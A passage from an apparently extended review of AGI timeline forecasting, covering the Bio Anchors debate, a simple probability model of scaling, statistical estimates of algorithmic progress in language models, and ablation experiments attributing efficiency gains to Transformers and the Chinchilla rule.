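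He supports this with an analogy to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once computers can draw that much power. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. They probably also use computation very differently, and he thinks comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it.

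In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky answers that computation has a track record as a predictor of AI progress that power lacks. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines had reached insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation is a better measure, because extra power would mainly be useful for doing more of it. He also sees more reason to expect researchers to match the brain's computational efficiency than its energy efficiency. This answers the analogy fairly well, but we can't work out from a steady relation between computation and ability how much computation is enough for AGI.

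*Biological Anchors* gives a similar analogy, in which a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build spaceships. He notices that the Moon travels through space, estimates its diameter at about 350 kilometres, and calculates when ships will be that large. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres, so ships need to grow 1,750-fold, or nearly eleven doublings. At 18 years per doubling, he gets 2052, the same year as the Bio Anchors median. The figures were chosen with this match in mind, according to the review. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate ship size when spaceflight depended on inventing rockets.

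The review then partly defends Bio Anchors on the grounds that compute can substitute for ideas, whereas the length of a ship can't. A program that searched every possible game of Go would play perfectly without any clever method, though it would need vastly more compute than exists in the world. We can therefore describe almost any missing idea as a way to do something with far less compute than it would otherwise take. This makes R finite in principle, but that may not help in practice, because a requirement of 10¹⁰⁰ FLOP still gives no date. A useful forecast depends on whether an amount of compute that somebody could afford would be enough.

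Yudkowsky uses the past to test the idea that knowledge reduces the compute needed for a given result. Bio Anchors assumes that the compute needed halves roughly every two to three years. By his calculation, knowledge gained between 2006 and 2021 would then have reduced it by a factor of about 50, so a researcher limited to 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 result with 50 times the compute. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 nobody could train very deep networks and there was no standard way to turn much more compute into much better results. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a machine-learning contest, averaged 107 separate models because nobody knew how to get the same benefit from one large model.

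Mark Xu gave a possible answer in a discussion reproduced in *Biological Anchors*. In his model, each method has a range of compute over which adding more helps, beyond which returns fall steeply. Within an old method's range, switching to a new one might be worth about a factor of ten in compute, which looks like ordinary algorithmic progress. The larger benefit is that the new method keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. Performance can then rise smoothly with compute over decades, even though no single method could have produced the whole rise.

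This explains how the trend could be smooth and Yudkowsky's test could still fail. But the trend continues only if researchers keep finding new methods in time. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised a similar objection, said she found it suspicious that one regular relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Shulman gives a reason why researchers might keep finding new methods. With more compute, they can run more experiments and try methods that only work at large scale, so knowledge partly depends on compute. Compute has also grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour in AI has grown by only a few, and he thinks hardware growth explains more of the progress. If he is even partly right, the graph of compute also contains some information about K(t), the factor Yudkowsky says we have no graph for.

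A critic who holds that the trend carries no information would have to be equally confident of AGI by 2040 whether compute grew tenfold every year or stopped growing tomorrow. Very few people would be, and most of those who think important ideas are missing would not.

### Little information, and what follows from ignorance

A critic can more easily defend the claim that the trend carries only a little information. Benson-Tilsen, who is close to this position, thinks today's language models should somewhat shorten people's estimates of the time until AGI, but he treats the supply of new ideas as the main constraint. On this view, learning that compute will grow twice as fast as expected should change the forecast a little.

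AGI could be near even though nobody knows how to build it. If we don't know how many ideas are missing, the number could be small. People often conclude from this ignorance that AGI must be far away, but neither Yudkowsky nor Benson-Tilsen argues that way. Benson-Tilsen says that because he doesn't know how many insights remain, they could be only a couple of decades away.

Yudkowsky makes the point through a character called Humbali, who tells him to be humbler and therefore expect AGI later, because a distribution spread over more years expresses more uncertainty. Yudkowsky asks him to consider a forecaster who notes that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and who puts the median another 50,000 years in the future. That distribution is extremely wide, but it implies a roughly 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali considers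 overconfident. A forecaster therefore needs evidence for a late date, as for any other claim about the world.

Karnofsky leans towards later dates. He says that he and Cotra both adjust their estimates conservatively because they place the burden of proof on claims of dramatic change, and that most of his case against early dates would be the lack of strong arguments for them. This policy is reasonable for many questions, but other people can start with a different default. One reader of his reply argued that the burden should be reversed when deciding how to prepare, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

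### The trend as a bound

Karnofsky's main defence of Bio Anchors is that it gives a soft upper bound on the date. Suppose a known approach would produce AGI if somebody could afford enough compute. By the time they can afford it, either they use that approach or somebody has already found a cheaper one. The bound holds even if we don't know what the cheaper approach is. He quotes passages in which Cotra makes this argument herself, and says Yudkowsky criticises her for assuming that AGI will come from existing methods when her report allows for others.

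In those passages Cotra expects her model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI in the near term, because data, testing and regulation may cause delays even when the compute is affordable. She expects it to underestimate the probability in the long term, because by then somebody may well have found an entirely different approach. She calls her result a rough central estimate.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence, arguing that an upper bound exists only if the known approach works, an assumption he called tentative and probably false. He guessed that GPT-3's exact architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3's performance, roughly where he expected GPT-4 to be. Karnofsky replies that he has something broader in mind, a system fairly similar to GPT with decades of further innovation and better training environments. He calls this version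 of the assumption "tentative and probably true". Language models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, but developers have also changed how they train them, so their progress doesn't cleanly test Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-3's exact architecture.

The disagreement over evolution is similar. One commenter suggested that evolution and human research explore possible designs so differently that we can't predict how much computation research will need from how much evolution used. Karnofsky answers that this difference doesn't matter as long as researchers use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, because he is setting an upper limit and needs to claim only that research will take no more computation than evolution did.

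Benson-Tilsen broadly accepts that a large enough simulated evolution would eventually produce AGI, but he doubts that this constrains the date much. Setting up the simulation would take new ideas, and he expects early attempts to produce almost nothing. Simulating the physical world in more detail takes more compute, and shortcuts that avoid this may remove whatever made natural evolution so inventive. Evolution also seems to have needed many steps that had to happen in order, and adding more chips doesn't shorten such a sequence.

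Even if the bound holds, it is weak evidence about the most likely date. Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was about 2060, but he knew several people who had used the same report, Bio Anchors, to reach medians no more than fifteen years away. If people expected AGI soon for other reasons, he did not think the report gave them an argument to change their minds.

### An illustration: when scaling may not be enough

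We can see how much these disagreements matter with a deliberately simple model, in which all the numbers are invented. Let q be the probability that no feasible amount of compute is enough without new ideas. If compute can be enough, suppose that R is equally likely to fall in each of the next W orders of magnitude above today's largest training run. Effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year (so g is now a logarithm, and 10x a year means g = 1). The probability of reaching AGI within T years by scaling is then

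P = (1 − q) × gT / W

as long as gT is no larger than W. The fraction gT/W is the share of the range that developers cross in T years, and 1 − q is the probability that there is anything in the range to find.

The table uses a range of twelve orders of magnitude and a period of five years. It compares growth of 10x a year with growth of about 1.8x a year, which is a quarter as fast on a logarithmic scale and so matches the fourfold difference in speed that Shulman describes.

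| Probability that new ideas are needed (q) | AGI within 5 years at 10x a year | AGI within 5 years at 1.8x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% |

Speeding up the trend quadruples the probability in every row, so Shulman's argument works in all of them. But the speedup adds about thirty percentage points when q is 0 and only about three when q is 0.9, because the increase is proportional to 1 − q. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement of compute and algorithmic progress can therefore still give five-year probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

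The weight Cotra gives to a requirement above all her anchors plays a similar role to a q of 0.1. Benson-Tilsen doesn't give a q, but his other numbers imply a rough value. With this range and 10x growth, developers would cross most or all of the twelve orders of magnitude in 10 to 15 years. To keep the probability of AGI in that period at or below 10%, q has to be about 0.9 or higher. That is quite confident for someone who says he doesn't hold very strongly that ideas are missing. He may be assuming a much wider range for R, or this may be another sign that his numbers are rough.

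The formula also shows how high q must be to rule out an early date. At 10x a year, the five-year probability falls below 1% only if q is about 0.98 or higher. Someone who says only that nobody knows whether scaling is enough can't claim that much confidence.

### What the even spread assumes

An even spread over orders of magnitude contains several assumptions, so it isn't a neutral way to express ignorance. The most important assumption is the width of the range, W. With q at 0 and 10x growth, the five-year probability is 83% if W is 6 and 21% if W is 24. No measurement supports the choice of 12. Forecasters usually justify a width by appealing to brains and evolution, so Yudkowsky can reject the table for the same reason he rejects Bio Anchors. Benson-Tilsen could accept the table and argue for a high q.

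The even spread also makes the next order of magnitude as likely to contain R as the twelfth. If a forecaster puts two-thirds of the probability in the upper six orders of magnitude, the five-year figure at q = 0 falls from 42% to 28%. Putting two-thirds in the lower six raises it to 56%. A forecaster who thinks current systems are close to AGI would favor the lower six, and that opinion has to come from looking at what the systems can do.

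Starting the range at today's largest run rules out smaller amounts of compute as enough for AGI, much as Cotra's correction for past training runs does. This is roughly right, but researchers may need a few years to learn what they can do with a given amount. The model also leaves out the chance that somebody finds the missing ideas within the five years, so P is the probability of AGI by scaling alone. The total probability is higher, perhaps much higher if q is large and few ideas are missing.

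Measuring g more accurately doesn't help with q. What happens as compute grows does provide some evidence, because each order of magnitude that passes without AGI makes it a little more likely that new ideas are needed. By Bayes' rule, after T years without AGI the updated value is

q′ = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − gT/W))

With the same range and 10x annual growth, five years without AGI would raise q only from 0.5 to 0.63. A forecaster who starts at 0.1 would move to 0.16, and one who starts at 0.9 would move to 0.94. The two would still disagree almost as much as before, despite a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, unless they had other evidence about whether current methods are enough.

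## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

To calculate a date for AGI from compute, a forecaster needs to know how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute required for a given result. Researchers mostly estimate this from models that developers have already trained, because training old and new designs at the same large scale to compare them directly would cost far too much. They collect each model's release date, training compute and performance, and attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to algorithmic progress.

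The rate of algorithmic progress is easy to estimate from two models. If a 2022 model matches the performance of a 2020 model using a ninth of the compute, the compute required fell by a factor of 3 a year. To estimate the rate from hundreds of models that differ in size, data and performance, researchers need a formula for how performance depends on size and data.

### The standard estimate for 2012 to 2023

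In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered about 400 models with results on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. For about 231 of the models, they had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data they needed.

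They started from a scaling law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data, and made each term shrink over time:

L = L∞ + (a / N^α) × e^(−ut) + (b / D^β) × e^(−vt)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and t is the number of years since a base year. The constants a, b, α and β describe how larger models and more data reduce the loss. The new constants, u and v, describe how much each term shrinks in a year if N and D stay the same. Most versions leave out L∞, which hardly affects the result and is hard to estimate precisely from such noisy data.

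A halving time follows from this in a few steps. After one year, a developer can divide N by e^(u/α) without changing the first term, and divide D by e^(v/β) without changing the second. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for the same loss falls by both factors multiplied together. The halving time in months is therefore

12 × ln(2) / (u/α + v/β)

The fitted values are 0.068 for α, 0.004 for u, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for v. That makes u/α about 0.06 and v/β 0.90, so the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 2.6 a year and halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeatedly refitted the formula to resampled data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reported a halving time nearly twice as long for image classifiers, 16 months, and Cotra used that estimate.

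On these estimates, nearly all the progress came from using data more efficiently, but the split between data and parameters is not robust. Neither u nor v is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When refitting raises one, it lowers the other, so only the combined rate is reasonably stable. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure can shift most of the estimated progress from data to parameters.

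Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula using leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one model from the data, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose lets a and b differ between text collections and keeps everything else the same. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. Another version predicted very slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave each collection its own rate of progress.

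Versions in which the exponents α and β change over time did about as well, explaining 88–91%. In those versions, the gain from new methods depends on scale, but the data aren't enough to determine whether it really does.

### How uncertain the eight months are

The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which the paper's abstract rounds to 5 to 14. The estimate is equivalent to a factor of 2.7x a year, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers, quotes 2–6x a year from a 2024 study, the same range after rounding.

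Other calculations from the same project give similar central estimates with wider intervals. Pooling the ten formulas that did best in cross-validation gives a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's 2026 review, whose author also worked on the original study, recalculated the interval with updated data. It lists 3x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 64x. The upper end is equivalent to a halving time of two months.

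In a simpler check, Ho and colleagues looked at how much compute later models used to match each of three well-known models. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level of performance, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. Some of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of model to match, which changes the estimated halving time by a factor of 2.5.

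From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods helped as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving, because early researchers never trained their designs with that much compute. The 22,000 figure comes from chaining smaller gains, and it is correct only if the methods of 2014 would have kept improving with thousands of times more compute. Yudkowsky doubts that the methods of 2006 would have done so.

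The two trends are hard to separate in the fit because developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time. The biggest change was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 46 times), or nearly two years of ordinary progress. When they removed transformers from the data, the central estimate of the halving time was still 8.8 months, but it was no longer statistically significant.

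The formula also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods, which is clearly false. If developers with better methods also tend to train larger models, for example, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the estimated rate in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. On a logarithmic scale, a ninefold slowdown would turn 2.7x a year into about 1.1x.

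Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop this assumption. They analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their regression separates the efficiency of each main developer from the progress shared by all developers. Matching a late-2024 score with the shared methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared efficiency grew a little over 3x a year. This is close to the older estimate, despite a different test and a later period.

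Mertens and colleagues also found that, even after adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A trend line fitted to a handful of models can therefore have almost any slope.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Developers now care about much more than predicting Wikipedia text, but models often reach the top score on newer tests within a year or two, which is too short to measure a trend. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, fitting these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a more capable model should score higher.

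They then related capability to training compute C:

capability = s × ln(C) + m

Here s is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and m is the quality of its methods and data. Estimating s required models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data, and the average s was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, m rose by 0.297 a year. At a fixed capability, ln(C) therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, a year, which means the compute requirement falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year. This is the newer estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite.

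The result depends heavily on s, which comes from only twelve models. The first generation of Llama gives 5x a year, the second gives 4x, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Together, their intervals range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it. If they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9x. They also assume that progress is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

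### Catching up with an existing capability

Governments that want to restrict dangerous AI need instead to estimate how soon somebody else could use a much smaller training run to match a capability that one company reached with an enormous one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that limits based on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

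*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year in 2023–2025. The author set about a dozen thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line gives 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60x. Taking other evidence into account, his overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

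The slopes of the lines for individual thresholds range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest is for a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, reached it with much less compute. The line is so steep because Grok 3 used so much compute, not because methods improved that much in a week.

A critic argued that models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, account for the whole result. Both are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training, so almost any later model of similar ability looks like a breakthrough. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause, but still considered the method too sensitive to choices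 that shouldn't matter, and preferred the median.

The author and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The author predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. The critic also agreed that 3x a year is too low an estimate for catching up to an existing model.

Some of this speed comes from moving computation from training to use. Newer "reasoning" models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which improves their scores without adding much to the training compute recorded in the database. To check his result, the author compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one used about a tenth of the training compute and performed better, but it cost more to run because it produced many more tokens.

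### The cost of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) measured how quickly the running cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost fell roughly 5–10x a year on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software engineering.

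Prices also fall because chips improve and competition reduces profit margins. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can download and offer them. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, about 1.4x. This leaves a fall of 3.2x a year for the science questions (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and 3.3x a year for mathematics (1.4x to 7.9x).

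These figures depend on keeping only the best-value models. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted figure for the science questions is 0.85x a year, which means no measurable fall. The rate also varies greatly with performance. Before the adjustments for competition and hardware, the price fell 31x a year for the highest range of science scores but only 1.7x for the lowest. The cost of running the best model at the time rose 3–18x a year, as developers built larger models that reasoned for longer.

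Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools this estimate for science questions with three others: the 8.4-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, a similar rate for image classification, and a much lower figure that counts only gains that don't depend on scale. The pooled rate is about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli aims to estimate the efficiency of running models and includes the training estimates only because the direct evidence comes from a few open models over a short period, so the pooled rate is a compromise between different quantities.

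### Why the rates differ

The table gives each rate as the factor by which the requirement falls in a year.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Uncertainty | What stays fixed | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95% interval) | Loss on standard text | Pretraining compute, across published models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x (95% intervals for three model families) | Capability on a scale built from 38 benchmarks | Training compute, using the most capable models |
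| MIRI | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80% interval around an overall guess of 20x) | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | Smallest training compute that reaches the score |
| Mertens and colleagues | a little over 3x (converted from 7.5x over about 20 months) | no yearly interval | MMLU-Pro score, adjusted for developer | Training compute, across all models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3x | 1.5x–6.8x (90% interval, science questions) | Benchmark score | Cost of running the best-value open models, after hardware gains |
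| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x (range used in simulations) | Performance on several different tasks | A mixture of training and running requirements |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x–50x (80% interval, judgement) | Capability in general | All training compute, including post-training |

Several of these numbers could be right at once, despite the gap between 3x and 60x. The smallest training run that matches an old model could shrink 20x a year while the typical run shrinks 3x, because some developers are much more efficient than others and the smallest run always belongs to one of them. Running costs can fall more slowly than training compute, or rise, as they did with the two Qwen models.

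It matters which rate a forecaster uses. In the equation E = C × A, the factor A describes the most advanced models. Catch-up rates describe how quickly other developers can match a model that already exists. Catching up is easier because those developers know the result is possible, may have read about the methods, and can train on the existing model's output.

The earlier example had nine orders of magnitude to go, with training compute growing 4x a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7x a year, the wait is just under nine years. If it grows 60x a year, the wait is just under four years, but this assumes that developers at the frontier can improve as quickly as those catching up with them.

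### What counts as progress

In all the training estimates, anything that improves performance without adding to the recorded training compute counts as algorithmic progress, even if nobody invented a better algorithm. Better data counts, for example, and the formula for text loss can't distinguish cleaner or more useful data from better use of the same data.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the earlier model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a more than thirtyfold reduction in compute because the calculation normally leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The reduction is real for anyone who wants to approximate BERT, but distillation doesn't let a developer who is already at the frontier go further with the same compute.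 The 2025 benchmark study tries to exclude distilled models, while the MIRI analysis keeps them because they are part of how developers catch up.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner, causes a similar problem. The 2024 study covers only pretraining. The later benchmark estimates include some of the score gains from post-training, but developers publish too little about how much compute it uses for researchers to account for it properly. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers also train for particular benchmarks, so some of the measured progress may not carry over to other work.

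Epoch AI finds it hard to explain its estimate that efficiency improves 10x a year by inventions alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough for that. Better data probably explains part of the gap, and experiments on older designs suggest that inventions whose savings grow with scale explain more of it.

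### The target is always a level that models have reached

To measure how quickly a compute requirement falls, researchers need at least two models that reached the same level of performance at different times. No such pair exists for AGI, so applying any of these rates to R means assuming that the compute needed for AGI falls as fast as the compute needed for tasks that models can already do.

Some evidence supports this assumption. The rates for text prediction, general knowledge and science questions are all roughly 3x a year, which suggests that the improvements are fairly general. But the rate isn't the same for every task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) used earlier models to estimate the highest scores developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked the estimates against later models.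 The estimated limits still held closely on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. Progress on a task that no model can do yet could follow either pattern.

The measurements would also look the same if LeCun is right and R doesn't exist for current methods, because developers would still learn to match each year's models with less compute the next year.

Tadepalli makes a related distinction in a model of AI research. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Both have to improve quickly enough for research to keep accelerating without more chips or more people. Efficiency is the more likely bottleneck in Tadepalli's simulations, and its growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty about whether this happens. But if capability stops improving,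 no amount of efficiency can make up for it, because the tasks that AI cannot perform limit the gain, as in Davidson's model. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about sixfold under Tadepalli's central assumption, compared with Davidson's eightfold.

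## Experiments on which inventions produced the efficiency gains

The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted implies that by 2023, better methods had helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but it doesn't show which methods were responsible. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new components and compared how much compute each needed. Most of the inventions they tested saved very little. Two changes produced most of the gain they could explain, and both save more compute in larger training runs.

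### Small inventions, tested one at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one part of a system with an older part and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than the full GPT-2. After each replacement, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how much the model's parameters change at each training step. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these models are very poor at predicting text.

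| Newer component | What it does | Compute saved on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser | Adjusts the size of the corrections separately for each parameter | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers within each layer | 1.17x |
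| Cosine schedule | Sets how the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05x |

We can't simply multiply these savings together. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer in which they reversed every change in the table except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate savings gives an expected compute requirement of 3.55 times the modern Transformer's, but the retro one needed only 1.33 times as much. Older components seem to work better with each other than in a modern model. The 1.33 comes from fitted curves. A direct comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, which is still less than 3.55.

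Going back to an LSTM, the design that Transformers displaced, raised the compute needed at this scale by only 7.9x. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports an earlier experiment on a larger model, a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, which, like the LSTM result, is far below 22,000.

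### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, which has to hold any detail needed later. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its window and determine which ones matter for predicting the next one.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer's advantage depends on scale by training both designs at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They used the same web text for both and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each amount of compute. The exponent b, which describes how quickly the loss above this floor falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

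The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the small inventions save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, it needs an amount proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39

and the saving from using a Transformer is therefore proportional to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4. The effect is already visible within the experiments, where the saving is about 8x at a loss of 5.3 and roughly 25x at a loss of 4.4. An invention like this is a scale-dependent improvement, a change of method whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute.

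### The balance of model size and data

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into size. With 100 times the compute, their formula makes the model 29 times larger and the dataset only 3.5 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, which in this case means ten times each. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced the error mainly to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments and to parameters they hadn't counted.

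Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 advice. By that formula, the 2020 advice and the Chinchilla rule are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.4 at 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³. The mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large, which may be part of the reason nobody noticed it for two years.

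### How much of the 22,000 this explains

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute of notable models in 2023, roughly 10²² FLOP. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers improves efficiency 352x and the Chinchilla rule improves it 3.7x. Everything else they counted contributes about 2.6x, and together the gains multiply to 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, make up 88% of this total in logarithmic terms. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, and they suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions could account for the difference.

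The total is very uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings might make LSTMs scale better, because few researchers have studied how to train large ones. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed a simpler optimiser was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until others found settings that closed most of the gap.

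The estimated share of gains that depends on scale could also be too low. The largest of the remaining gains comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few parts of the network process each token. Gundlach and colleagues put this gain at 2x and treat it as constant at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another of 20x at 10²⁰. The two estimates differ, but in both the gain grows with compute.

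The exact total is therefore weak evidence. The finding that Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with compute is stronger evidence, because it appears directly in the training runs.

### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in year 0, when a Transformer needs a twentieth as much compute as an LSTM, and then invent nothing more. If they keep increasing training compute by 4x a year, then with the exponents above, the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, each year.

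| Year | Training compute | Compute saved relative to an LSTM | Compute saved relative to the year-0 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20x | 1x |
| 2 | 16 | about 60x | 1x |
| 4 | 256 | about 170x | 1x |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 500x | 1x |

A researcher who compared each year's model with an LSTM would report steady algorithmic progress with a halving time of about 15 months, but one who compared it with the first Transformer would report none. Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for a series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers and find that efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary Transformers.

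Ho and colleagues' statistical method could in principle distinguish these cases, because its estimate of progress should be zero if later models did no better with the same compute. But training runs grew as methods changed, so their data are compatible with either explanation.

Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 when measured at the compute developers actually used each year, but about every 13 months when measured at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

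### Byrnes's breakdown and the nanochat check

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses these results to argue that people put very different things under the heading of algorithmic progress. He is an AI safety researcher and says he has no experience of training language models. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself have probably saved less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats several other kinds of progress separately:

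- methods that let a model handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify
- software tuned to particular chips, which can't improve forever because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity
- better training data, including work by paid experts and text written by larger models
- changes such as reasoning training and the use of tools, which he doesn't think we can measure properly as efficiency

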